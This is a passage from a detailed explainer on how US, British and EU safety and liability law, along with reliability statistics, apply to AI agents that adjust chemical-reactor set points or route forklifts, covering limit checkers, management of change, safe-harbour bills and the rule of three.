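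Equipment must comply with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Such practices are well established for the trip. In 2000 OSHA accepted an American standard for these systems, which the US edition of IEC 61511 has since replaced. Almost no such practices exist yet for the agent. A nonbinding appendix to the rule advises employers who depart from the usual codes to document that their design suits its purpose, and a company with an agent should probably do the same.

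Unlike negligence law, the rule also covers near misses. Employers have 48 hours to start investigating any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. Without a limit checker, the agent would set off the trip about three times every four years. Each shutdown would probably need an investigation, and after two or three of them the company would find it hard to explain why it still had no checker.

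### When a new model or prompt counts as a change

Before changing a covered process, an employer must follow a written procedure called management of change. The employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same type.

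Installing the agent is clearly a change, but most of its 200 daily adjustments are not, because the appendix lets operators make adjustments within the established limits and requires a review only outside them. Although the appendix was written for human operators, the same reading makes sense for an agent. This reading also gives the company a strong reason to set the limit checker to the documented limits, since any command beyond them would need a review that the agent can't carry out.

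A new model version almost certainly counts as a change too. The appendix lists "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment, and the company can hardly treat the new version as a replacement in kind when nobody specified how the old one would behave. The company could write a specification requiring the model to pass a fixed set of tests. Passing them would be useful evidence, but two models can pass the same tests and still respond differently to an odd maintenance note.

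The rule covers changes to both programs and operating procedures, so it covers changes to a prompt, which is partly a program and partly an operating procedure written in English. It is less clear how much review a new prompt needs. The appendix accepts a checklist and an authorised person's review when the effect of a change is minor and well understood. Correcting a spelling mistake might qualify. Adding "prefer the lower end of the range when steam is expensive" looks almost as harmless, but it could alter hundreds of set points a week.

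If the developer of a hosted model updates it without notice, the employer may break the rule, because it can't review a change it doesn't know about. The employer therefore needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the developer to give warning before retiring it. Even then, the employer will have to carry out some reviews on the developer's timetable.

The rule's pre-startup safety review fits AI agents less well. When a modification is big enough to change the written safety information, employers must complete a review before hazardous chemicals enter the process. But engineers may connect an agent over the network while the reactor is full and running. Careful companies will do a review anyway, but others could argue that none was due because no start-up took place.

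Enforcement is the weak part of regulation. In 2025 OSHA's maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The lower figure is about a quarter of what the limit checker costs each year, though OSHA can cite several violations at once and add daily penalties if the employer doesn't fix them. Inspections are also rare. The AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, has estimated that federal OSHA would need more than 180 years to visit every workplace it covers, although inspectors visit dangerous plants more often.

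### Gross disproportion in Great Britain

British law starts from a broader duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees, and anyone else their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. Breaking this duty is a crime even if nobody gets hurt, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The Coal Board could escape liability only by showing that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it failed to do so. The Hand formula lets a company omit a precaution that costs more than it saves, but British law requires the precaution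 unless its cost is far greater than its benefit.

The Act doesn't specify how much greater. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on the size of the risk. These figures don't bind a court, but they give a rough idea of how one would judge the reactor's precautions.

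| Precaution | Cost ÷ expected loss prevented | Hand formula | Gross disproportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit checker | 0.4 | Required | Required |
| Approval of the four riskiest changes a day, with a checker | 0.9 | Required | Required |
| Better trip at $50,000 a year, with a checker | 3.8 | Not required | Arguable |
| Approval of every change, without a checker | 4.4 | Not required | Arguable |
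| Approval of every change, with a checker | 44 | Not required | Not required |

Having a person approve all 200 daily changes would cost $400,000 a year to prevent $9,125 of loss, which fails both tests by a wide margin. An American company could refuse the better trip, but a British one might have to buy it and might also need more approvals. Each daily approval costs about $2,000 a year, so if the company had to spend up to 10 times the loss prevented, up to 45 approvals a day would be justified, provided the danger were spread over that many changes.

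The table counts the whole $50 million loss, but an employer might object that the Act protects people, not the employer's plant. If only $5 million of the loss is harm to people, the ratio for the better trip rises to about 38, which is a respectable defence. But British regulators don't accept such calculations as an excuse for falling below established good practice. If ordinary engineering practice calls for a trip on this reactor, the company needs one whatever the ratio.

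Some British regulations are more specific. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to make due allowance for the faults to be expected in use when they choose control systems. Mistakes are to be expected from language models, so a warehouse company would struggle to defend using an agent whose mistakes could cause a collision. The duty has no minimum size, so it covers even a single forklift. Large chemical sites also come under separate rules on major accidents, and the most hazardous sites must revise their safety reports before making significant modifications.

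### What the British regulator says about AI

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most of this law, treats AI as one more source of risk. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects safety at work and reduce the risks, including cyberattack, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes AI risk will eventually stop being novel. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 and is studying whether people in hazardous industries lose skills when they let AI do their thinking.

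The Act also places duties on suppliers. In a parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the UK government confirmed that section 6 applies to AI software for use at work. Suppliers must do whatever testing is necessary to ensure that the software is safe, but the Act leaves them to devise the tests. That is reasonable for ladders, because their makers know how they fail, but it is much less helpful to a company deciding how many thousand simulated shifts an agent should run before it controls a reactor.

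Colin Chambers (2025), a scientist at HSE, proposes adapting the methods that process engineers already use, such as fault trees and layers of protection, to cover AI hazards like gaps in the training data and accuracy that drifts over time. His proposal isn't necessarily HSE policy. If HSE adopted something like it, British companies would have a much clearer idea of what to do, without any change to the 1974 Act.

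### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU product law places most of its duties on manufacturers. The Machinery Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023) applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. The regulation fits forklifts better than chemical plants, though a reactor with a motor-driven stirrer may count as machinery. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer and must meet the same requirements.

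Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an approved outside body must assess six categories of product. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the six, which include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirm that all six require outside assessment.

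The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, so it's unclear whether the term covers a language model. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense. But the lawmakers meant to exclude software that can't learn and only carries out programmed functions, and that doesn't describe a language model either. The Commission's guide might have settled this, but by 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the Regulation applies, its drafters had still not agreed on the chapter on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

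The question doesn't arise for most plant agents because they aren't safety components. A safety component has to perform a protective function, whereas an agent that chooses routes or temperatures runs production. An agent that can shrink a forklift's detection area is a less clear case. The limit checker has a protective function, but it is a conventional program that can't learn, so this rule doesn't require outside assessment of it. The rule is therefore much stricter for AI that protects people than for AI that creates the danger.

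The logging rules have the same gap. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published* explains that manufacturers of self-evolving machines must make it possible to record the data behind each decision by safety software. The Regulation sets a retention period of one year for this data and five years for records of new versions of safety software. Connected machines must also record software modifications, according to Conformance's *Machinery Regulation*, which might include a new prompt. After a collision, a forklift might therefore have a record of why its scanner did not stop it, but not of why the agent sent it down that aisle.

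Adding an agent to old forklifts can make the deployer their legal manufacturer, but only if the change counts as a substantial modification. The European Parliament and Council treat a change the manufacturer did not plan as substantial only if it makes the machine more dangerous and also requires certain extra protection. That protection must be either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. If the existing scanners still deal with the danger, the deployer remains a user under this law. Because the new product liability directive follows product safety rules here, the deployer is also less likely to become a manufacturer under that directive.

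### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on deployers, mainly those that use "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, these deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before putting the system into use. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

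Many plant agents fall outside the high-risk category. A system can qualify through a list of uses, which covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The list doesn't include making chemicals or moving pallets. A system can also qualify if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs outside assessment.

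In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, with no bearing on safety, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever their purpose. An agent that saves steam on a reactor therefore counts as a safety component only if the trip and the limit checker are poor. A company with poor safeguards may have more duties under the AI Act as a result, which seems right, but it would have to admit that its safeguards were poor.

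| Agent in the EU | High-risk? | Article 26 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Sets temperatures in an ordinary chemical reactor | Usually not | – |
| Supplied as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Runs pumps at a waterworks, where its failure would endanger people | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
| Routes forklifts that have conventional scanners | No | – |
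| Controls the forklifts' detection areas | Possibly, but under machinery law | – |
| Gives order pickers tasks based on their individual behaviour | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

The last row comes from the Act's rules on employment, which treat an agent as high-risk if it sends an order picker to the far aisle because she walks fast. The Act doesn't classify an agent that steers a forklift towards her as high-risk.

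The Omnibus also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight, logs and incident reports. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes such changes as a way to avoid duplicate obligations. But the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. Unless the Commission adds a similar provision, a water company will have an AI-specific duty to monitor a high-risk agent, but a warehouse company with high-risk AI in its forklifts will have no such duty.

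The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A waterworks that buys its agent in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years by leaving the agent unchanged, which gives it an incentive not to install a better model.

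The AI Act already requires every deployer in the EU to support AI literacy among its staff. Older EU laws require employers to assess risks at work and provide safe equipment, and sites with large amounts of dangerous substances must manage modifications much as OSHA requires. These older laws probably matter more to the chemical company than the AI Act does.

### Late rules, thresholds and unspecified behaviour

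Critics of regulation rightly say that rules lag behind technology. OSHA's process safety rule is 34 years old. The EU wrote its AI rules early but postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Broad duties stay applicable for longer, and the 1974 Act, for example, covers language models without amendment. But a company that must do whatever is reasonably practicable has to guess what a court will think that requires, and rules were supposed to remove that uncertainty. Official guidance is the best compromise, because HSE can revise it much faster than Parliament can change a statute.

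Thresholds leave many plants out. A US site with 1,400 pounds of chlorine and no other covered chemical is not subject to the process safety rule, although its AI agent may be no better than the one at a larger site. The rule's appendix even suggests that small firms cut their stocks to get below the threshold. Smaller stocks also make a large release less likely, so the suggestion does more than help firms avoid the rule.

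A more serious problem is that OSHA lists chemicals, not reactions, and ordinary chemicals can react violently. The US Chemical Safety Board studied 167 serious accidents from 1980 to 2001 that involved such reactions, and over half involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules did not cover. The rules might not cover the reactor in the example. Employers outside the rules still have a general duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, but they don't have to write a hazard analysis or review changes.

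The hardest objection is that the rules assume equipment with a full specification. Replacement in kind makes sense for a valve, but not for a language model, which lacks one. Regulators can avoid part of this problem by regulating what the agent can change. OSHA already makes covered plants record their safe limits. It could also require plants to enforce those limits with a limit checker, and forbid designs that let the agent edit its own limits.

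This would still miss damage that builds up within the limits. In the earlier example, the agent's temperature swings used up the reactor vessel's design life in less than three years, but OSHA's rule allows five years between hazard analyses.

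## Does following a safety standard prove reasonable care?

In a US negligence case, following IEC 61511 is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. A chemical company will probably cite its compliance in court after a runaway reaction, and functional safety engineers would consider that a strong answer because the standard reflects decades of experience with dangerous plants. British courts give more protection to employers who relied on official guidance. EU law gives standards a formal role, but mostly in the sale of products.

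### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of stronger winds, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios, which they had bought themselves, did not work.

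Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, held tugs responsible for not carrying radios, even though most towing companies did not supply them. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is good evidence of reasonable care but never defines it, since a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it would have brought the tugs a warning they could not get any other way.

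The case did not require Hand to go that far. The trial judge had found that nearly all coastal tugs carried radios. Hand discounted the radios that belonged to crews, noted that only one company supplied radios, and concluded that the industry had no custom. He thought that without a custom, a court could simply say that the companies with radios were right and the others were too slack.

AI agents in plants are at a similar stage. Joo and Kim put a limit checker between their agents and the air-handling plant, while Hofmann and colleagues connected a model to a spray-coating machine without one. A court could side with the more careful team, although it would prefer evidence from working chemical plants. It might also hear from operators elsewhere who disconnected the same agent after the same warning. The masters of two of the tows that took shelter gave similar evidence, which Hand valued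 highly because they had made their decisions before anyone sued.

### Breaking a rule and obeying one

Violating a statute can by itself prove that a company breached its duty of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required when a car hit and killed him. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself, not just evidence of negligence. Most US states follow this rule, called negligence per se. It applies when the violator has no good excuse and the statute aims to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim.

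Suppose the chemical company changed the agent's prompt without the review that OSHA's process safety rule requires, and the new prompt caused the runaway. Some state courts would treat the violation as negligence per se, and others only as evidence of negligence. The scaffolder could rely on the violation more easily than the family next door, because OSHA's rules protect workers. The family would do better to rely on a similar Environmental Protection Agency rule, which covers many of the same plants and protects the public.

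Breaking a safety rule hurts a company's legal defense much more than following one helps it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complying with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury can still find the company negligent, because statutes usually set a minimum. For example, a company that knows its agent is wearing out a reactor vessel risks being found negligent if it waits for the next hazard analysis that OSHA requires.

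A few states, such as Texas and Michigan, give manufacturers more protection by presuming that they are not liable if their product met a government safety standard covering the danger that caused the injury. The claimant can rebut this presumption. It currently does little for makers of plant agents because no such standard exists for those agents.

### A noise limit in the knitting industry

British law gives more protection to employers who follow official guidance. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). It concerned a woman who had lost some of her hearing at a knitting factory. Until 1989, the noise there averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. A government code of practice from 1972 recommended a limit of 90.

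The court held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until 1988, when a European proposal for a lower limit became generally known. It allowed average employers another two years to introduce protection, so they were not liable before 1990, and Mrs Baker lost. The two dissenting judges thought employers should have realised from the code and other material available by 1976 that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing. Ear protection was not very expensive.

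The majority was stricter with two larger employers. These employers understood by 1983 that some workers would suffer harm below the limit, so they were potentially liable from 1985. The Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work* attributes this partly to their greater resources and research. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, all five judges took the employer's duty from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), where the judge said that an employer may follow an established practice unless it is clearly bad, but must keep up with developing knowledge.

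A chemical company with its own process safety department resembles the larger knitting firms. If its engineers know from TR 5469 how hard some AI is to check, the company can't rely for long on an older code that doesn't address the problem. The company also might not get two years to adapt, because it can disconnect an agent in an afternoon.

Codes matter more in Britain now than when Mrs Baker sued, because an injured worker now usually has to prove negligence. Mrs Baker also relied on a duty in the Factories Act 1961 to keep workplaces safe. For accidents since October 2013, breaking health and safety regulations usually gives an injured worker no separate right to compensation.

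### Harmonised standards in the EU

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act both work this way. A manufacturer can meet the requirements another way, but then it has to show that its own solution satisfies them.

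The presumption helps with regulators but does not determine who pays for an injury. Under the new product liability directive, obeying the law gives a manufacturer a complete defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so following a voluntary standard isn't enough.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in a contract dispute, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). A building in Dublin had cracked because the crushed stone under its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The court held that the presumption attached to a harmonised standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of proper quality for sale.

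Harmonised standards help deployers even less, because the presumption of conformity is for manufacturers and national law still governs negligence. Germany's highest civil court, for example, treats DIN standards as private recommendations that may reflect accepted practice or lag behind it.

### A trip that fails one test and passes the other

With a limit checker, the reactor has 0.000365 runaways a year, or one in about 2,740 years, and an expected loss of $18,250 a year. Suppose the company can buy a better trip, which fails 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200, for an extra $30,000 a year. The agent and checker still send the trip 0.073 dangerous commands a year, so

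0.073 × 0.001 = 0.000073 runaways a year, or one in about 13,700 years

0.000073 × $50 million = $3,650 expected loss a year

The company's target of one runaway in 10,000 years requires the better trip, but the Hand formula does not, because the trip saves $14,600 a year, about half its cost.

If the company decides not to buy the trip and the reactor runs away, its lawyers will show a US jury the calculation, and the family's lawyers will point to the target. US courts generally admit a company's own safety rules as evidence but don't let them define reasonable care, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. A judge would therefore probably leave the decision to the jury, which may react badly to the calculation. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation, where there was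 evidence that Ford had known of cheap ways to make the Pinto's fuel tank safer and had not used them.

The target is also weaker evidence than it looks, because IEC 61511 lets the company set it. If the company had decided to accept one runaway in 2,500 years, the same reactor with the same trip would have met its target. So before giving much weight to compliance, a court should find out who chose the target, when, and why. A company that relaxed its target just after receiving a quotation for the better trip would need a strong justification for the change.

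In Britain, the company would have a weaker case for refusing. The trip costs about 2.1 times what it saves if the court counts the whole $50 million, which is hardly a gross disproportion. The ratio rises to about 21 if it counts only the harm to people.

The two tests give different results only over a certain range of error rates. If the agent makes a dangerous change more often than about once in 48,700, the better trip is worth its cost and both tests require it. If the rate is below about one in 365,000, the existing trip meets the target and neither test requires the better one. The example assumes a rate of one in 100,000, so a company that refuses the better trip because of its cost is relying on the true rate being less than about twice its estimate.

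A company can also meet the safety target and still be negligent under the Hand formula. Suppose it buys the better trip and meets its target. For $500 a year, it could also have the agent pause whenever a thermometer's reading stops changing, which would halve the remaining expected loss and save $1,825. Leaving out the pause would be negligent because it costs less than the loss it would prevent. Like the tugs' radio, the pause is cheap enough that a court could require it even if the rest of the industry doesn't use it.

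### Voluntary guidance and unfinished standards

The guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but a US lawyer can offer it as evidence of what a careful company would have considered, because the court decides what reasonable care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the US for this reason, citing the tugboat case. The case only partly supports this argument, because it shows that following common practice may not protect a company but doesn't show that a court will treat a voluntary document as a minimum.

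Britain's 1972 noise code was also only guidance, yet it protected employers for more than a decade. It set a numerical limit, so an employer could measure the noise and know whether it complied. CISA and its partners don't say how much control an agent may have when no person is in the loop. They also acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly about office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. The guidance therefore helps an injured person more than a deployer. It is good evidence that the deployer knew of the risks, but the deployer would have trouble showing that it had complied.

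Draft standards have less authority than published ones. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on Mrs Baker's case notes that the court treated the first draft of the European noise directive as only a proposal, and thought nobody should have relied on the material behind it. But discussion of the European proposals helped the larger employers understand the danger, which made them liable earlier. The unfinished TS 22440 could have a similar effect. A court is unlikely to fault a company for not following a draft, but a company whose engineers helped write it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the problems the draft addresses.

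A finished standard may also fail to cover the software in use. In the tug case, Hand found a statute on radio irrelevant because it required transmitters, for calling for help, and the tugs had needed receivers. Similarly, compliance with IEC 61511 is good evidence that the company took care over its trip, which matters a great deal if the reactor overheats. But if the harm comes from brittle plastic made at too low a temperature, the trip is irrelevant, and the company needs other evidence that it supervised the agent properly.

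### Proposals for a safe harbour

Some companies and campaigners want certainty in advance, through a safe harbour that gives a company some protection from liability if an approved independent body certifies its AI. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan by Fathom, which promotes the idea, to introduce such bills in several US states. California has gone furthest so far. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records the first version of its bill, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) covers the much weaker law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would go further than California's law, and Sen. Lummis's office's *Rise Act Text* proposes federal immunity that would not require certification.

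| Proposal | Whom it protects | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Anyone sued over a certified system | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, as amended after April 2025 | Developers | Presumption of reasonable care, which the claimant can rebut |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Nobody automatically | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive |
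| Ohio H.B. 628, as introduced | Developers and deployers | Presumption against liability, which the claimant can rebut only with clear and convincing evidence |
| RISE Act, US Congress | Developers, when licensed professionals use their products | Immunity for certain errors if the developer publishes key information about the model |

Supporters of the California bill, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary government agencies and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date. Legal protection would give companies a reason to volunteer.

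The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the original bill would do the opposite of what its supporters wanted. A certified developer would have little reason to look for new dangers, and a deployer would have a reason to avoid looking, because it would lose the defence only for intentional misconduct. Certifying bodies would compete for customers and might lower their standards to attract them. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can't sue the company or the developer. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already take good standards into account, so a company that meets one doesn't need immunity.

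The argument about incentives is weaker for the reactor than for the forklift. If $45 million of the $50 million cost of a runaway is the company's own plant and lost production, immunity from lawsuits removes only a tenth of its potential loss. The $60,000 limit checker would still prevent about $148,000 a year of the company's own expected losses. When a forklift hits an order picker, almost all the harm is to her. Workers' compensation law usually already protects her employer from being sued, so a safe harbour for the forklift's maker could leave her with nobody to sue for full damages.

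Ohio's bill deals with some of these problems. The presumption applies only to the particular risk that the certifying body checked, and only in the part of the market it is licensed for, so a certificate for office agents would not cover one that runs a reactor. The body has to keep monitoring what it certifies, and it can lose its licence if a certified system causes serious harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. But the injured person would face a higher standard of proof than in an ordinary negligence case, which is hard to justify when the company holds most of the evidence.

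The RISE Act helps deployers less. PYMNTS lists engineers among the professionals the act covers, so a developer might claim immunity when a licensed engineer uses its model at a plant. It is less clear that an engineer is "using" an agent that changes set points overnight with no one watching. The company that employs the engineer would get no such protection.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a cap on liability instead, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the available insurance. A cap on a company's total losses would work like bankruptcy in Shavell's argument, and if it were low enough, the limit checker would not be worth buying. A cap on compensation alone would have less effect on a company with a valuable plant. Either way, the certificate would have to require the checker, because the company might have no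 financial reason to install it.

Protecting the certifying bodies as well would be worse. A federal draft of June 2026 would have protected them, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Combined with a state law that protects the certified company, the draft could leave an injured person with no claim against either the company or the people who wrongly called its system safe. The FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would require the largest developers to retain independent verifiers while preserving general liability law and state regulation of deployers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no safe harbour in the bill.

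### What would settle the question

Following a published specification would probably be enough to prove reasonable care in Britain, if the specification were official and clear. HSE's planned guidance on AI would need requirements that a company can check, such as a rule that agents must not be able to change their own limits, to protect employers as the noise code did. TS 22440 might eventually supply the technical detail. Neither document would bind a US jury, but a company that ignored a finished international standard would be in a much worse position than one that ignored a draft.

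In the US, only a statute can make compliance with a safety standard conclusive proof of reasonable care, and California's legislature chose not to do this. The state's new law may not change what courts do, since they could already consider an audit. California has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the independent bodies. Other states may go further, but Virginia has so far only ordered a study, according to Fathom (2026).

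That leaves the courts, which are slow. The appeal court decided the tugboat case more than four years after the storm. Because it was an admiralty case, there was no jury, and the judges could decide for themselves what equipment a tug should carry. In an ordinary injury case, the jury decides whether the company was careless, and an appeal court usually considers only whether the evidence could support the verdict. A company that fears an unfavourable precedent can settle before a court rules, as Character.AI and Google did. If an agent injures someone in 2027 and nobody settles, the first appellate ruling might not arrive until 2031. It might bind only one state's courts, and plants might no longer use the model involved.

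## Can testing show that an agent is reliable enough?

A chemical company that can't prove reasonable care by citing a safety standard may try to prove it with test results. Testing can show that an agent's error rate is fairly low, but not that it is low enough for the agent to run a dangerous reactor without other protection. The calculations for the reactor so far assume that one in 100,000 of the agent's set-point changes is dangerous. The company would have to run the agent for about four years without a dangerous change to confirm even that rate.

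### The rule of three

Suppose each change has the same probability p of being dangerous, whatever happened before it. The probability that n changes in a row are all safe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so

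p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three.

| What the company wants to show | Rate of dangerous changes | Clean changes needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a limit checker and the existing trip, approving every change costs more than it saves | 1 in 2,300 | 6,900 | 5 weeks |
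| With a limit checker and the better trip, the reactor meets its safety target | 1 in 73,000 | 219,000 | 3 years |
| The agent is as good as the example assumes | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.1 years |
| With a limit checker and the existing trip, the reactor meets its safety target | 1 in 365,000 | 1.1 million | 15 years |
| The agent is 100 times better than the example assumes | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 411 years |
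| The reactor meets its target with no protection at all | 1 in 730 million | 2.2 billion | 30,000 years |

The top row would help the company if an injured person's lawyer argued that somebody should have approved every change, because five weeks of clean results largely answer that argument. The bottom row shows why functional safety engineers won't rely on the agent alone.

A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent whose true rate of dangerous changes is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of making at least one in 300,000 changes, and so of failing. To have an even chance of passing, its true rate would have to be less than a quarter of the rate the company is trying to show. The company could plan a longer test that allows one dangerous change, but that would take about 474,000 changes, or six and a half years.

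An agent that never changed anything would pass easily, so the company also has to measure whether the agent does any useful work.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions the agent will face later. If the company speeds up the test by letting the agent make 2,000 changes a day, the agent will reach 300,000 in five months. But ten small corrections to one batch provide little more information than one, and the agent may not have run the reactor through a summer.

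### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

The general argument comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They were thinking of computers in airliners, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability. They calculate the probability that it will run for a further time t as

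t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After four years without a failure, the reactor's agent would have an 80% chance of completing a fifth year without one, but only a 12% chance of completing thirty more. It would have a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without failure only after testers had watched it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Most of the confidence therefore has to come from sources other than testing, but Littlewood and Strigini find those sources weak too. For a record of n successes in n attempts, they put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If an integrator's ten previous agents all proved reliable enough, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough too, assuming it is the same kind of product as the others.

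Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first. In test data for a military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total running time rose almost twelvefold.

One solution is to design the plant so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time took this approach by barring assessors from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their original message still held. But they had never proposed a limit for all software, and they objected to people quoting figures like 1 in 10,000 as one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing somebody will pay for.

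According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC recommends statistical testing in one part of IEC 61508 but accepts in another that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What simulation adds

Testing an agent in simulation takes much less time than testing it on a real plant. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on a simulated reactor, where it took about 52 seconds to deal with each fault. At that speed, one computer could run 300,000 cases in six months, and a hundred computers could run them in two days. Engineers can also simulate emergencies that nobody would stage on a real reactor, such as a cooling valve that sticks shut.

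Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing eases the shortage of test cases but leaves doubt about whether the tests themselves are right. Someone has to build the simulated plant and write the rule for judging whether each result is acceptable, which software testers call the oracle. If the simulated reactor leaves out a side reaction, an agent can pass 30 million tests without ever being tested on that reaction.

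An experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz gives some idea of how much results in simulation can differ from results on real equipment. They used GPT-3.5 to control two laboratory heaters and a simulation of them. Its average temperature error was about 0.6 degrees in the simulation and 1.0 on the real heaters. A conventional PID controller had smaller errors in both settings, about 0.2 degrees in the simulation and 0.8 on the real heaters.

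Timing explains part of the difference. The researchers paused the simulated heaters while the model chose its next action, but the real ones kept heating. The temperatures had changed by the time the model checked its plan, so it had to revise its answers more often and took an average of 34 seconds per decision instead of 12. An extra 0.4 degrees doesn't matter on a laboratory heater. But engineers could easily pause a simulated reactor in the same way, and conditions in a real one may keep changing while the model decides.

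### After a model update

A test run without failures is evidence about only the version of the model that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault can make the program. A new version of a language model usually changes far more than a repair does.

If the developer replaces the model every six months and the company counts only changes made by the current version, its record never exceeds 36,500 changes. By the rule of three, a record of that length with no failures supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 12,000, however many years the company has been using agents.

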